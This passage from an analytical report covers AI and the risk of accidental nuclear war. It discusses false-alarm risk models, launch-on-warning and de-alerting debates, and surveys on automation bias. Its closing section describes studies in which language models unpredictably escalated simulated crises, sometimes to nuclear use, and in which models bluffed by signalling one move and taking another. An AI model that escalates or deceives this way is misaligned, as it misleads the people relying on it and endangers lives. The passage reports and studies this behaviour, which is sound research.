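In symbols, *R = λ × b × ℓ*. An alarm is "believed" if officers take it seriously enough to ask the president, or the Russian equivalent, for a decision. Barrett and colleagues calculate *R* separately for calm periods and crises, then add the results. They also include nuclear terrorist attacks that look like a strike by the other country, but these contribute little to the total.

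One risk model treats false alarms as a *Poisson process*, meaning that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The probability of at least one mistaken launch in *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*Rt*), where *R* is the average number of mistaken launches per year. If *R* is 0.009, that probability is 0.9% over one year and 36% over fifty.

A crisis makes an alarm easier to believe. In calm periods, an alarm normally needs support from two kinds of sensor before it can reach the president. In a crisis, the model also counts lesser alarms, which are far more numerous, if officers cannot resolve them in time.

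The chance that an alarm stays unresolved is *e*^(−*w/y*), where *w* is the time leaders have to decide and *y* is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. In a supplement, Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. They give 16 minutes as the most likely decision time for Russian leaders who see long-range missiles coming in a crisis, which leaves about 1% of alarms unresolved. For American leaders who see submarine missiles coming, the figure is 3.25 minutes, which leaves 40% unresolved. Russian leaders would have almost no time to decide about submarine missiles, so nearly every such alarm would stay unresolved.

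The evidence for the other inputs is thin:

- **Crises.** The most likely rate is one in 50 years, based on the Cuban missile crisis, and each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. With the full range of rates in the model, this works out at an average of about 14 hours of crisis a year.
- **Alarm rates.** The model applies NORAD's counts from 1977 to 1983 to both countries and to all later years, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Even the old counts are uncertain. They include only two threat assessment conferences for 1978, although Odom had counted three by 21 June.
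- **Chance of launch.** Barrett and colleagues knew of only one calm-period alarm that led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and of none in a crisis.

They turned this near-absence of cases into a probability with a standard statistical rule. It first treats every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then lowers the estimate each time a leader receives an alarm and does not launch. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives one in three for calm periods and one in two for crises. These numbers mostly reflect the starting assumption, so they are not evidence that leaders would launch so readily. Someone who thinks leaders would nearly always wait could reasonably use one in 100, and the estimated risk would fall in proportion.

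### Results and what drives them

| Estimated probability of a mistaken launch per year | If leaders might launch in calm periods | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries take their forces off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

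The first column ranges from one mistaken launch in about 5,000 years to one in 14 years. Crises account for roughly half of the mean risk in that column, though they take up only about 14 hours a year.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far rules out only the highest estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one was enough to reject, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk above 8%. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%. The Stanford professor Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1%, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. The similarity between his estimate and that of Barrett and colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they took their crisis rate from his work.

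The National Academies (2023), in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, concluded that with such large uncertainties, it was unclear how relevant an overall estimate was to policy. They saw more value in using risk analysis to compare options. Comparisons are more reliable because many errors affect both options. For example, if the true crisis rate is half the assumed one, the risk from crises falls by about half with or without the change in submarine patrols.

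The inputs whose uncertainty mattered most included the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences, whether the apparent attack came from land or from submarines, and the chance of launch. The submarine measure gives officers more time to resolve false alarms but does not change the number of them.

Halving the rate of false alarms would reduce the risk estimated by Barrett and colleagues by less than half. They estimate the chance that officers will believe a false alarm partly from how many past alarms officers dismissed. If there were fewer alarms, there would also be less evidence that officers can be relied on to dismiss the next one.

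### How AI could change each factor

AI could move every factor in the model in either direction.

| Factor | How AI could lower it | How AI could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year (*λ*) | Recognise glare, debris and announced launches | Report on weaker evidence, or misread unfamiliar events |
| Chance that an alarm is believed (*b*) | Compare separate sensor feeds and point out contradictions | Replace those feeds with one confident assessment |
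| Chance that leaders launch (*ℓ*) | Leave more time to question the warning | Present strike options sooner, or make the country's own missiles look more exposed |
| Share of time in crisis | Help officials understand what a rival's forces are doing | Make leaders more willing to enter a crisis they think they can manage |

The factors also affect one another. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) compared how far the Americans and Russians trusted their warning systems. The American system had a reputation for reliability, so operators might not question a credible false alarm. The Russian system had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and its operators had learned to distrust it. Podvig therefore thought the American system might have fewer serious false alarms but a higher overall risk of a launch caused by one. He opposed foreign help to repair the Russian system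 because confidence in it might rise faster than its accuracy.

Podvig offered this as a plausible argument, without data on how operators behave. Distrust is also risky, since operators might dismiss a real attack. But the mechanism could apply to AI. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out that a warning program will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time. Its users may take this long record as proof of accuracy, although the record doesn't show how the program would respond to an actual attack.

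Suppose that AI cuts serious false alarms from two a year to one every five years, but the chance that officers believe each one rises from 2% to 20%. The rate of false alarms that officers believe, *λ × b*, is 0.04 a year both before and after. A peacetime test would show the 90% fall in false alarms but not the rise in belief that cancelled it out.

### The case for launching before impact

Missiles in silos cannot move, so an attacker knows where to aim. If the defender can launch them before the attacker's warheads land, the attacker may hit only empty silos. Podvig acknowledges that the option to launch on warning can also calm a crisis, because a government that can save its most vulnerable missiles this way has less reason to use them first. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launch on warning because Russia's forces might not survive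 a disarming first strike.

Command systems may be even more vulnerable than missiles. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, summarises Bruce Blair's argument that neither superpower could be sure of organising its planned retaliation after a large attack. Blair thought this pushed both towards launch on warning, whatever their official policy. Ford, a former US official, replies that having an option does not commit a president to using it. Both countries have also spent heavily on submarines and other forces meant to survive an attack.

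Critics of launch on warning dispute how much it adds to deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that enough American missiles would survive a first strike, and that the United States could have more weapons per target afterwards than before. Falcone and colleagues explain that an attacker empties many of its own silos when it strikes, so the defender no longer needs to hit them. George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, three former heads of US Strategic Command, have called for the United States to abandon the policy.

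Some of the doubters were strong supporters of nuclear deterrence. The strategist Herman Kahn thought an enemy might find a way to deceive the warning system, or might not believe that a president would launch on evidence that could be wrong. According to the National Security Archive, Odom advised the White House to cancel the launch-on-warning option because explosions from the initial U.S. attack could destroy U.S. missiles launched later.

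The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues for having land-based missiles. Without them, an enemy might destroy the bombers at their bases and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the silos, but it does not require a quick launch, because an attacker must use many warheads against the silos whether or not the missiles have been launched.

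The case for launch on warning is stronger for a country that relies on exposed land-based missiles than for one with many warheads at sea. Podvig found that submarines carried most of the American warheads likely to survive a first strike, while Russia depended more on land-based missiles.

### De-alerting and the race to restore readiness

*De-alerting* means making reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch nuclear weapons. Crews could store warheads away from their missiles, leave guidance equipment off submarines, or flip a switch in each silo that blocks outside launch signals. The switch might add only a few minutes, while separate storage could add hours or days. If the delay is longer than an enemy missile's flight, leaders have time to find out whether warheads have landed before they can retaliate.

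Advocates want this delay because they doubt that better procedures can catch every error. Ford describes how Scott Sagan applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to nuclear command. When a system has many interacting parts and leaves people little time to improvise, some failures will surprise its designers, and extra safety equipment adds parts that can interact. De-alerting gives people time to deal with a failure nobody foresaw.

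Ford accepts that false alarms are a real danger but sets out three objections to this remedy:

1. **A race to restore readiness.** In a crisis, each side would fear being caught unprepared and would hurry to make its missiles ready. Whichever finished first would have a reason to strike before the other caught up. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany felt it had to defeat its enemies before Russia finished mobilising.
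2. **Verification.** If each side can see the other's missiles, it will notice the first step back towards readiness and may start racing. If it cannot see them, each has a reason to cheat. Ford's worst case is one in which both secretly keep some missiles ready and each believes that the other has none.
3. **Vulnerability.** A submarine that had to return to port for its warheads would be easy to attack, even with conventional weapons. A few central warhead stores would also give an enemy fewer targets to destroy.

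The US government reached a similar conclusion in its 2010 *Nuclear Posture Review*, although Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert". The review warned that if forces were taken off alert, an enemy might attack before the United States had finished restoring them to readiness. Supporters of de-alerting sometimes cite the reductions of 1991 as a precedent, but Ford answers that those cuts mostly involved weapons that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted any more.

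Podvig replies that countries could de-alert their missiles in secret. A missile that cannot launch quickly is safer from accidents whether or not a rival can verify its condition. If a country took its missiles on and off alert covertly, an attacker could never be sure of catching them unready, and no visible signal would start a race. Each country could do this without a treaty. Barrett and colleagues support the idea in their model but warn that one side might learn to detect the other's alert status first. AI surveillance could make that more likely.

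Blair accepts that a rushed return to readiness would be dangerous. He proposes dispersing the stored missiles and warheads in protected places and restoring readiness in stages. Forces already on alert, and inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would then stabilise the crisis. Ford notes that this concedes part of the sceptics' case, since it relies on some forces being ready.

Under several proposals, the United States and Russia would each keep about 500 warheads on high alert, but Russia would still have a reason to launch on warning. Podvig calculated that, if both countries kept their usual mix of weapons, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike at that level than with the 2005 force.

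The danger of a race to re-alert seems greatest if a country de-alerts all its nuclear forces, including submarines. If it de-alerts only its land-based missiles and keeps well-hidden submarines ready to retaliate, the winner gains much less. That makes partial de-alerting easier to defend for the United States than for a country whose submarines are few or easy to find.

### Current postures

*Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* lists 400 Minuteman III missiles on constant alert in 2026, with four or five missile submarines typically at sea. The American posture has changed little, though disagreement about what to call it can hide this. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *No Launch on Warning*, US spokespeople have sometimes denied a policy of "launch on warning" while acknowledging "launch under attack", although both terms can describe a launch before any enemy warhead explodes.

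Russia's posture is harder to establish. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Russia had never disclosed how far it relied on launch on warning. He believed it did not rely on this option in peacetime, because its radars detected missiles too late. Soviet planners had expected an attack only after a crisis, which would give them time to disperse their forces and raise readiness. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appears to be nearly complete. The site affects where Russia can keep warheads, but does not show how quickly Russia would launch them.

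New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the two countries could then deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks. A country that put extra warheads on its silo-based missiles would risk losing more warheads if it waited out an attack before launching them.

China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes a US assessment that China "probably made progress" in 2024 on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before an enemy's first strike detonates. Erickson (2025), citing the same Pentagon report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes,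 and that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as evidence that it could launch many from silos at once.

Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system under this posture. They worry more that reliance on AI could weaken any check between two kinds of sensor.

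### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

Suppose that AI gives American leaders three more minutes to decide about an apparent submarine attack. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the decision time rises from 3.25 to 6.25 minutes, and the share of alarms that stay unresolved falls from 40% to 17%. But if planners use the three minutes for something else, such as preparing more complicated strike options, the share stays at 40%. If leaders keep the extra time and AI also halves the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the share falls to about 3%.

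Militaries used past improvements in warning partly to gain time for judgment and partly to support plans that depended on fast reactions. Ford reports that American satellites added about 15 minutes to the expected warning of a Soviet land-based missile attack and gave officers a second kind of evidence to compare with radar. Yet Blair and Sagan argue that the command system became more brittle over the same period, as launch plans came to depend on quick reactions. Strategic Air Command also used better warning to keep its bombers on the ground, which left crews dependent on an early alert. Soviet planners, by contrast, recalled that faster launch orders had given leaders more time to confer.

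The pressure for speed continues. A critic in War on the Rocks examined proposals by Nuño and Standley, who want the United States to train its nuclear crews to respond promptly to surprise launch orders. In principle, quicker crews would let a president decide later. They would also make a launch in the last few minutes more practical, and therefore more tempting to plan around.

A government could make it a rule to use the saved time for checking. Barrett and colleagues estimate that waiting for a second kind of sensor takes about five minutes in a long-range missile attack, so five minutes saved elsewhere could offset the wait. But leaders could waive the rule in a crisis, and Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that both countries would accept evidence from one kind of sensor when tensions are high.

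A policy of riding out an attack would more firmly prevent planners from turning faster detection into an earlier launch, because no missile could leave before enemy warheads landed. Planners could still use the extra time to check the warning, move leaders to safety and get bombers off the ground. The policy is credible only if enough weapons and communications survive, so Ford recommends strengthening command systems until a president has no need to launch on warning. He also recommends missile defences, but a rival might see them as a way to block its own retaliation.

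Falcone and colleagues support a compromise called "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. The strike would go ahead even if the president died or lost contact with the forces. The president would no longer have to choose within minutes between launching and doing nothing, and minutes saved by AI would become extra time to cancel. But if communications failed after a false alarm, the president might be unable to cancel the strike, whereas under the present system the same failure would not launch one if the president had given no order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might try to cause this by faking an attack and then cutting communications, though they expect the delay and backup links to make it harder.

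## Survey experiments on automated threats and machine advice

Two of the least certain numbers in the risk model by Barrett and colleagues are the chance that officers believe a false alarm and the chance that leaders then launch. There are too few real cases to estimate either, so researchers have presented volunteers with invented crises and changed one detail at a time, such as whether a person or a computer controls the weapons, or whether advice comes from an analyst or a program. These experiments can show that a detail changes what people say they would do, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a real crisis.

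### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a machine would carry it out, as the theory of tying hands predicts. They set their scenario in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still rules Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. The story then has two versions:

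- In the *non-automated* version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to the Russian military.
- In the *automated* version, Russian AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

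Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in using missiles or aircraft anyway, a measure of whether the threat worked. Finally, they estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed out.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
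|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 members of the UK Parliament |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
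| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, automation nearly doubled the share of people who strongly opposed defying Putin, from 10.9% to 20%, but overall support for defying him stayed between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected a backlash, with people in the automated version feeling more threatened by Russia and wanting higher military spending, but they found no significant sign of one. They suspect that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed those answers close to the end of the scale.

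The 2023 wording may have exaggerated the effect because it said that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, whereas a real system might include an override. For the 2024 surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who had the final say. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the fall in support for defying it was no longer statistically significant.

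### Why the three surveys disagree

According to the theory, automation makes nuclear use seem more likely, and the other side gives way for that reason. Both effects appeared in the 2023 survey. In 2024, the public found the automated threat more believable but did not clearly give way to it. MPs gave way more often, though they did not find the threat more believable.

Chance could explain the public's results. In 2023, overall support for defying Putin differed by only about five percentage points between the versions. Even if half of the 2024 sample had read each version, random variation could have moved such a difference by about six points in either direction, so a real effect of about five points could easily have gone undetected.

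The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs gave the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it when a machine was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Someone who considered only the average chance of nuclear use would treat the two threats alike, so this explanation works only if MPs, like many people, also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

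They also suggest that MPs could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. On that view, automation gave MPs an excuse but did not change their estimate of the danger. The survey did not measure how sure MPs felt or what they expected voters to think, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The MPs' result could also be due to chance. Nine points is about ten people out of 117. If automation had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 2% of the time on a single question. But Schwartz and Horowitz compared the MPs' answers to three questions. If those questions were independent, at least one such difference would appear about 6% of the time.

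Fear of an accident cannot explain why MPs backed down, because they did not think automation made one more likely. It also does not fully explain why the public did. The survey question covered accidents that could happen even if NATO stayed out, so holding back aircraft would not remove that danger unless fighting would make a false alarm more likely.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects on opinion as "meaningful but modest" and note that large shares of MPs and the public did not change their views.

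### What the Estonia scenario leaves out

The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine existed. A real government would have to work this out for itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that if automation gives a state leverage, the state has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated its weapons. The experiment therefore measures how people react to an automated threat that they have good reason to think is real. A doubtful threat would probably have less effect.

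Respondents also risked nothing by answering. A prime minister in that position would consult allies, receive secret intelligence and probably talk to Moscow. Surveys of the public still have some value, because leaders pay attention to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments finding that elites generally respond to experimental changes in the same way as the public. But the MPs they surveyed differed from the public on two of the three main questions.

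All three surveys concern one country and one crisis. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to defend Estonia, which may have made people more willing to defy Putin. But Russia's history with Perimeter may have made the automated threat easier to believe.

The surveys also measure only what the threatening government gains. They record participants' guesses about the added risk of an accidental launch, but nobody knows how accurate those guesses are. A leader reading the results would have an estimate of the extra leverage but no comparable estimate of the extra danger. Tests of warning software have the same imbalance.

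### Advice on identifying an aircraft

Most military AI leaves the decision to a person, so its effect depends on how people treat its advice. They can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (*automation bias*) or reject it even when it is more reliable than the alternative (*algorithm aversion*).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy:

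1. They learned which features to look for and practised on five pictures, finding out after each whether they had been right.
2. They then judged ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.
3. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.
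4. They could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

The main result is that people with a middling background in AI, measured by a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

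The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The people with the highest scores changed their answers less often than complete beginners did, which could mean they judged the advice better or were just more stubborn. Another result points to better judgement, because among people who had done badly when practising, the share of advice they used correctly rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

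People who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by just under two percentage points. People followed the human more often than the AI when both were described as extensively tested, but they followed the AI more often when both were still being tested, apparently because they expected an unfinished program to be better than a partly trained analyst.

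### West Point cadets and civilians

Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians because they work under time pressure, or less prone because of their training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

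Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in rounds where the AI gave advice and participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. These are about twice as high, apparently because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, roughly half of the total. By either measure, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

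Rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion seems doubtful. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, and 45% of all rounds counted as aversion, then about 90% of the rounds in which it was right counted as aversion. The count therefore probably includes many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

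Algorithm aversion is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. But the survey does little to show how common such rejections are.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they read about testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not. For the comparable members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets.

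Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in an adviser described as tested as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This habit is good only if the description is accurate, and in the experiment it was not, because the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. A missile-warning program could truthfully be labelled "extensively tested" even if all of its test attacks were simulated. Officers with the cadets' habit would then trust its warnings more because of the label, although simulated tests are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real attack.

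Several features of the samples limit the comparison:

- **Skill.** Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. People who know the answer have less need of advice. The adjusted figures take practice scores into account, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill.
- **Timing.** The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common.
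- **Nationality and sex.** The cadets attended an American academy and 72% were men. The public sample came from nine countries and 43% were men.
- **Choice.** Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.
- **Rank.** The cadets had yet to become officers, and none had years of experience with a single warning system.

Cadets receive training in AI, but the study cannot show that the training caused the difference. The study tested only whether people act on a wrong suggestion, but automation bias can also lead people to do nothing because the machine has raised no alert, which in missile warning would mean missing an attack.

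Participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft, which may be the most important difference from nuclear command. Officers who see only one assessment merged from all the sensors cannot check it this way, so the cadets' low error rates may not apply to them.

### Advisers in a fictional crisis

Another exercise found distrust of machines among people closer to policy. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise that Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, with US State Department funding. The players, who included policy specialists and AI researchers, acted as national security advisers during a crisis between four fictional countries. They first decided whether to adopt AI in nuclear command. Later rounds introduced software that merged data, recommended decisions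 and chose targets, as well as an enemy that attacked the decision software.

The players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. They worried that they had no thorough accuracy figures for the software and that an enemy might have corrupted its data, especially when several data streams fed one system. Some pointed out that leaders learn how much to doubt a human intelligence report but have no similar sense of how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate those reports are.

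Trust also depended on the software's purpose. Players mostly accepted a program meant to reduce casualties but argued about one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it performed, though they did not feel comfortable using it. Keeping its estimates from influencing decisions might be difficult, since an adviser who has seen an alarming estimate cannot easily ignore it.

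Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how much more the players trusted people, and they call for more research on this. They also think the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which technical questions to ask. The exercise therefore shows what well-informed people say when they have time to question a system, and a president and a few generals might not be as sceptical.

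### A false warning of a nuclear attack

An undergraduate thesis came closer to the situation Petrov faced in 1983. In it, 113 people judged five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they read 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that the student had written but presented as the work of an AI trained on military data.

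After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI had been reliable every time for one group and had made one obvious mistake for another. In the last crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched a first strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
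| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one earlier mistake | 9.1% |

After four correct assessments from the program, nearly a third of the group trusted it enough to start a nuclear war despite the visible evidence. Four correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a program that guessed at random between attack and no attack would get all four right one time in 16.

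The experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 participants, so a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably. About two-thirds of participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a person, so the thesis cannot show whether participants trusted the machine in particular or would have followed any adviser with a good record.

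After seeing the AI fail once, people apparently went back to using their own judgement. But the final warning was false, so the thesis does not show whether the same people would also have rejected a true one. Participants also had to decide whether to launch, whereas Petrov only had to judge a warning and report his conclusion to his superiors.

### Why trust varies so much

Participants in the thesis study trusted the software too much, the tabletop players distrusted it, and the cadets rarely followed its incorrect advice. These results can all be right because the participants encountered the software under different conditions.

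The clearest difference is that the thesis participants had just watched the AI succeed four times, while the tabletop players used unfamiliar software with no record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This fits Podvig's worry that officers may not question a warning system with a good record.

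People also respond to what others tell them about a system's accuracy. A single phrase about testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers. The tabletop players asked for accuracy figures but did not get satisfactory ones. A military buyer could therefore raise or lower its crews' trust through its training manuals without changing the software.

Time pressure may also matter, though the evidence is indirect. The tabletop players had long discussions, while participants had under two minutes in the thesis and a few seconds in the aircraft task. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about three and a half percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also changed the time limit, so they do not isolate the effect of time pressure.

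None of these experiments tested blame, because a bad choice could not end a participant's career or destroy a city. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. For a president, this would favour waiting over launching. But if a warning officer's checklist says to pass on the computer's alert, the officer would have to defend holding it back, even if that is the safer choice.

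Procedures can produce the same error without any bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that if a military orders its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not the person at the screen. Testing individuals would not detect this problem.

Individual error rates are also a poor guide to how groups will perform. If three officers each had an 8% chance of accepting a false alarm and judged it independently, all three would accept it about once in 2,000 false alarms. But officers who have watched the same program perform well for years are likely to trust it on the same alarms. In the worst case, the chance that all three accept a false alarm would be close to 8%.

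### More information than leaders can weigh

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never recommends a strike. They say it could overwhelm leaders with warnings, images and interpretations that arrive faster than anyone can digest them. Some of this material would be false, but accurate information could also do harm. They imagine software that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official who reads this as a possible sign of preparation.

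According to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

The argument's psychological basis is that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which psychologists call *psychic numbing*. The main evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). One experiment described a winnable ground war against Iran in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin report that 31.6% supported the strike when it would kill 100,000 and 27.6%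 when it would kill 2 million.

When the participants then reconsidered with both strikes as options, support for the one that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. The strike that would kill 100,000 looked moderate by comparison.

That result is relevant to software that recommends military options. A program that gave a president several accurate strike plans could make the least destructive one seem reasonable merely by listing it beside worse ones. However, the rise to 40% does not cleanly measure this effect, because the same people were answering a second time and some may have changed their minds after thinking about the question again.

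Other results point to motives that better information would not remove. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. The psychological effects increased support for strikes most among people with strongly punitive attitudes.

The surveys support the claim that accurate facts do not guarantee good judgement, but they provide much less support for the claim about overload. Participants read a short, clear description and did not have to sort through conflicting reports. They also chose whether to use a nuclear weapon to shorten a war, whereas a leader who receives a false warning believes that an attack is already under way. The results Slovic and Lin cite also do not depend on AI. A direct test of overload would give two groups the same false warning but place one group's copy among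 dozens of other reports.

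## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act as leaders or advisers in invented crises. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues started this line of work in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a simulation ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

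### How a model plays a wargame

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the crisis has to be described to it in writing. On each turn, the researcher's program sends a *prompt* that sets out the model's role, the scenario, the actions it may choose and a record of what has happened so far, which is the model's only memory of earlier turns. The model replies with a choice and usually an explanation. The program then applies the rules of the game, updates the record and sends the next prompt.

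Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes one of the more elaborate games of this kind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. It worked like this:

1. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. State Alpha had more warheads and a cautious president, while State Beta had a larger army and an unpredictable premier.
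2. A scenario described the crisis, such as a race for scarce minerals or a fear that the other side was about to strike first.
3. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do (its signal) and separately chose what it actually did (its action). The two did not have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing.
4. The models picked actions from a ladder of 30, which ran from complete surrender to nuclear war against cities. Each rung had a hidden number. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.
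5. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side on the higher rung, in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game outright.
6. The next prompt showed each model its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, along with any major deceptions from further back.

Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that moved the action up by one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. Only the model that took the action was told that the escalation was accidental.

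### Nuclear use and deadlines in Payne's games

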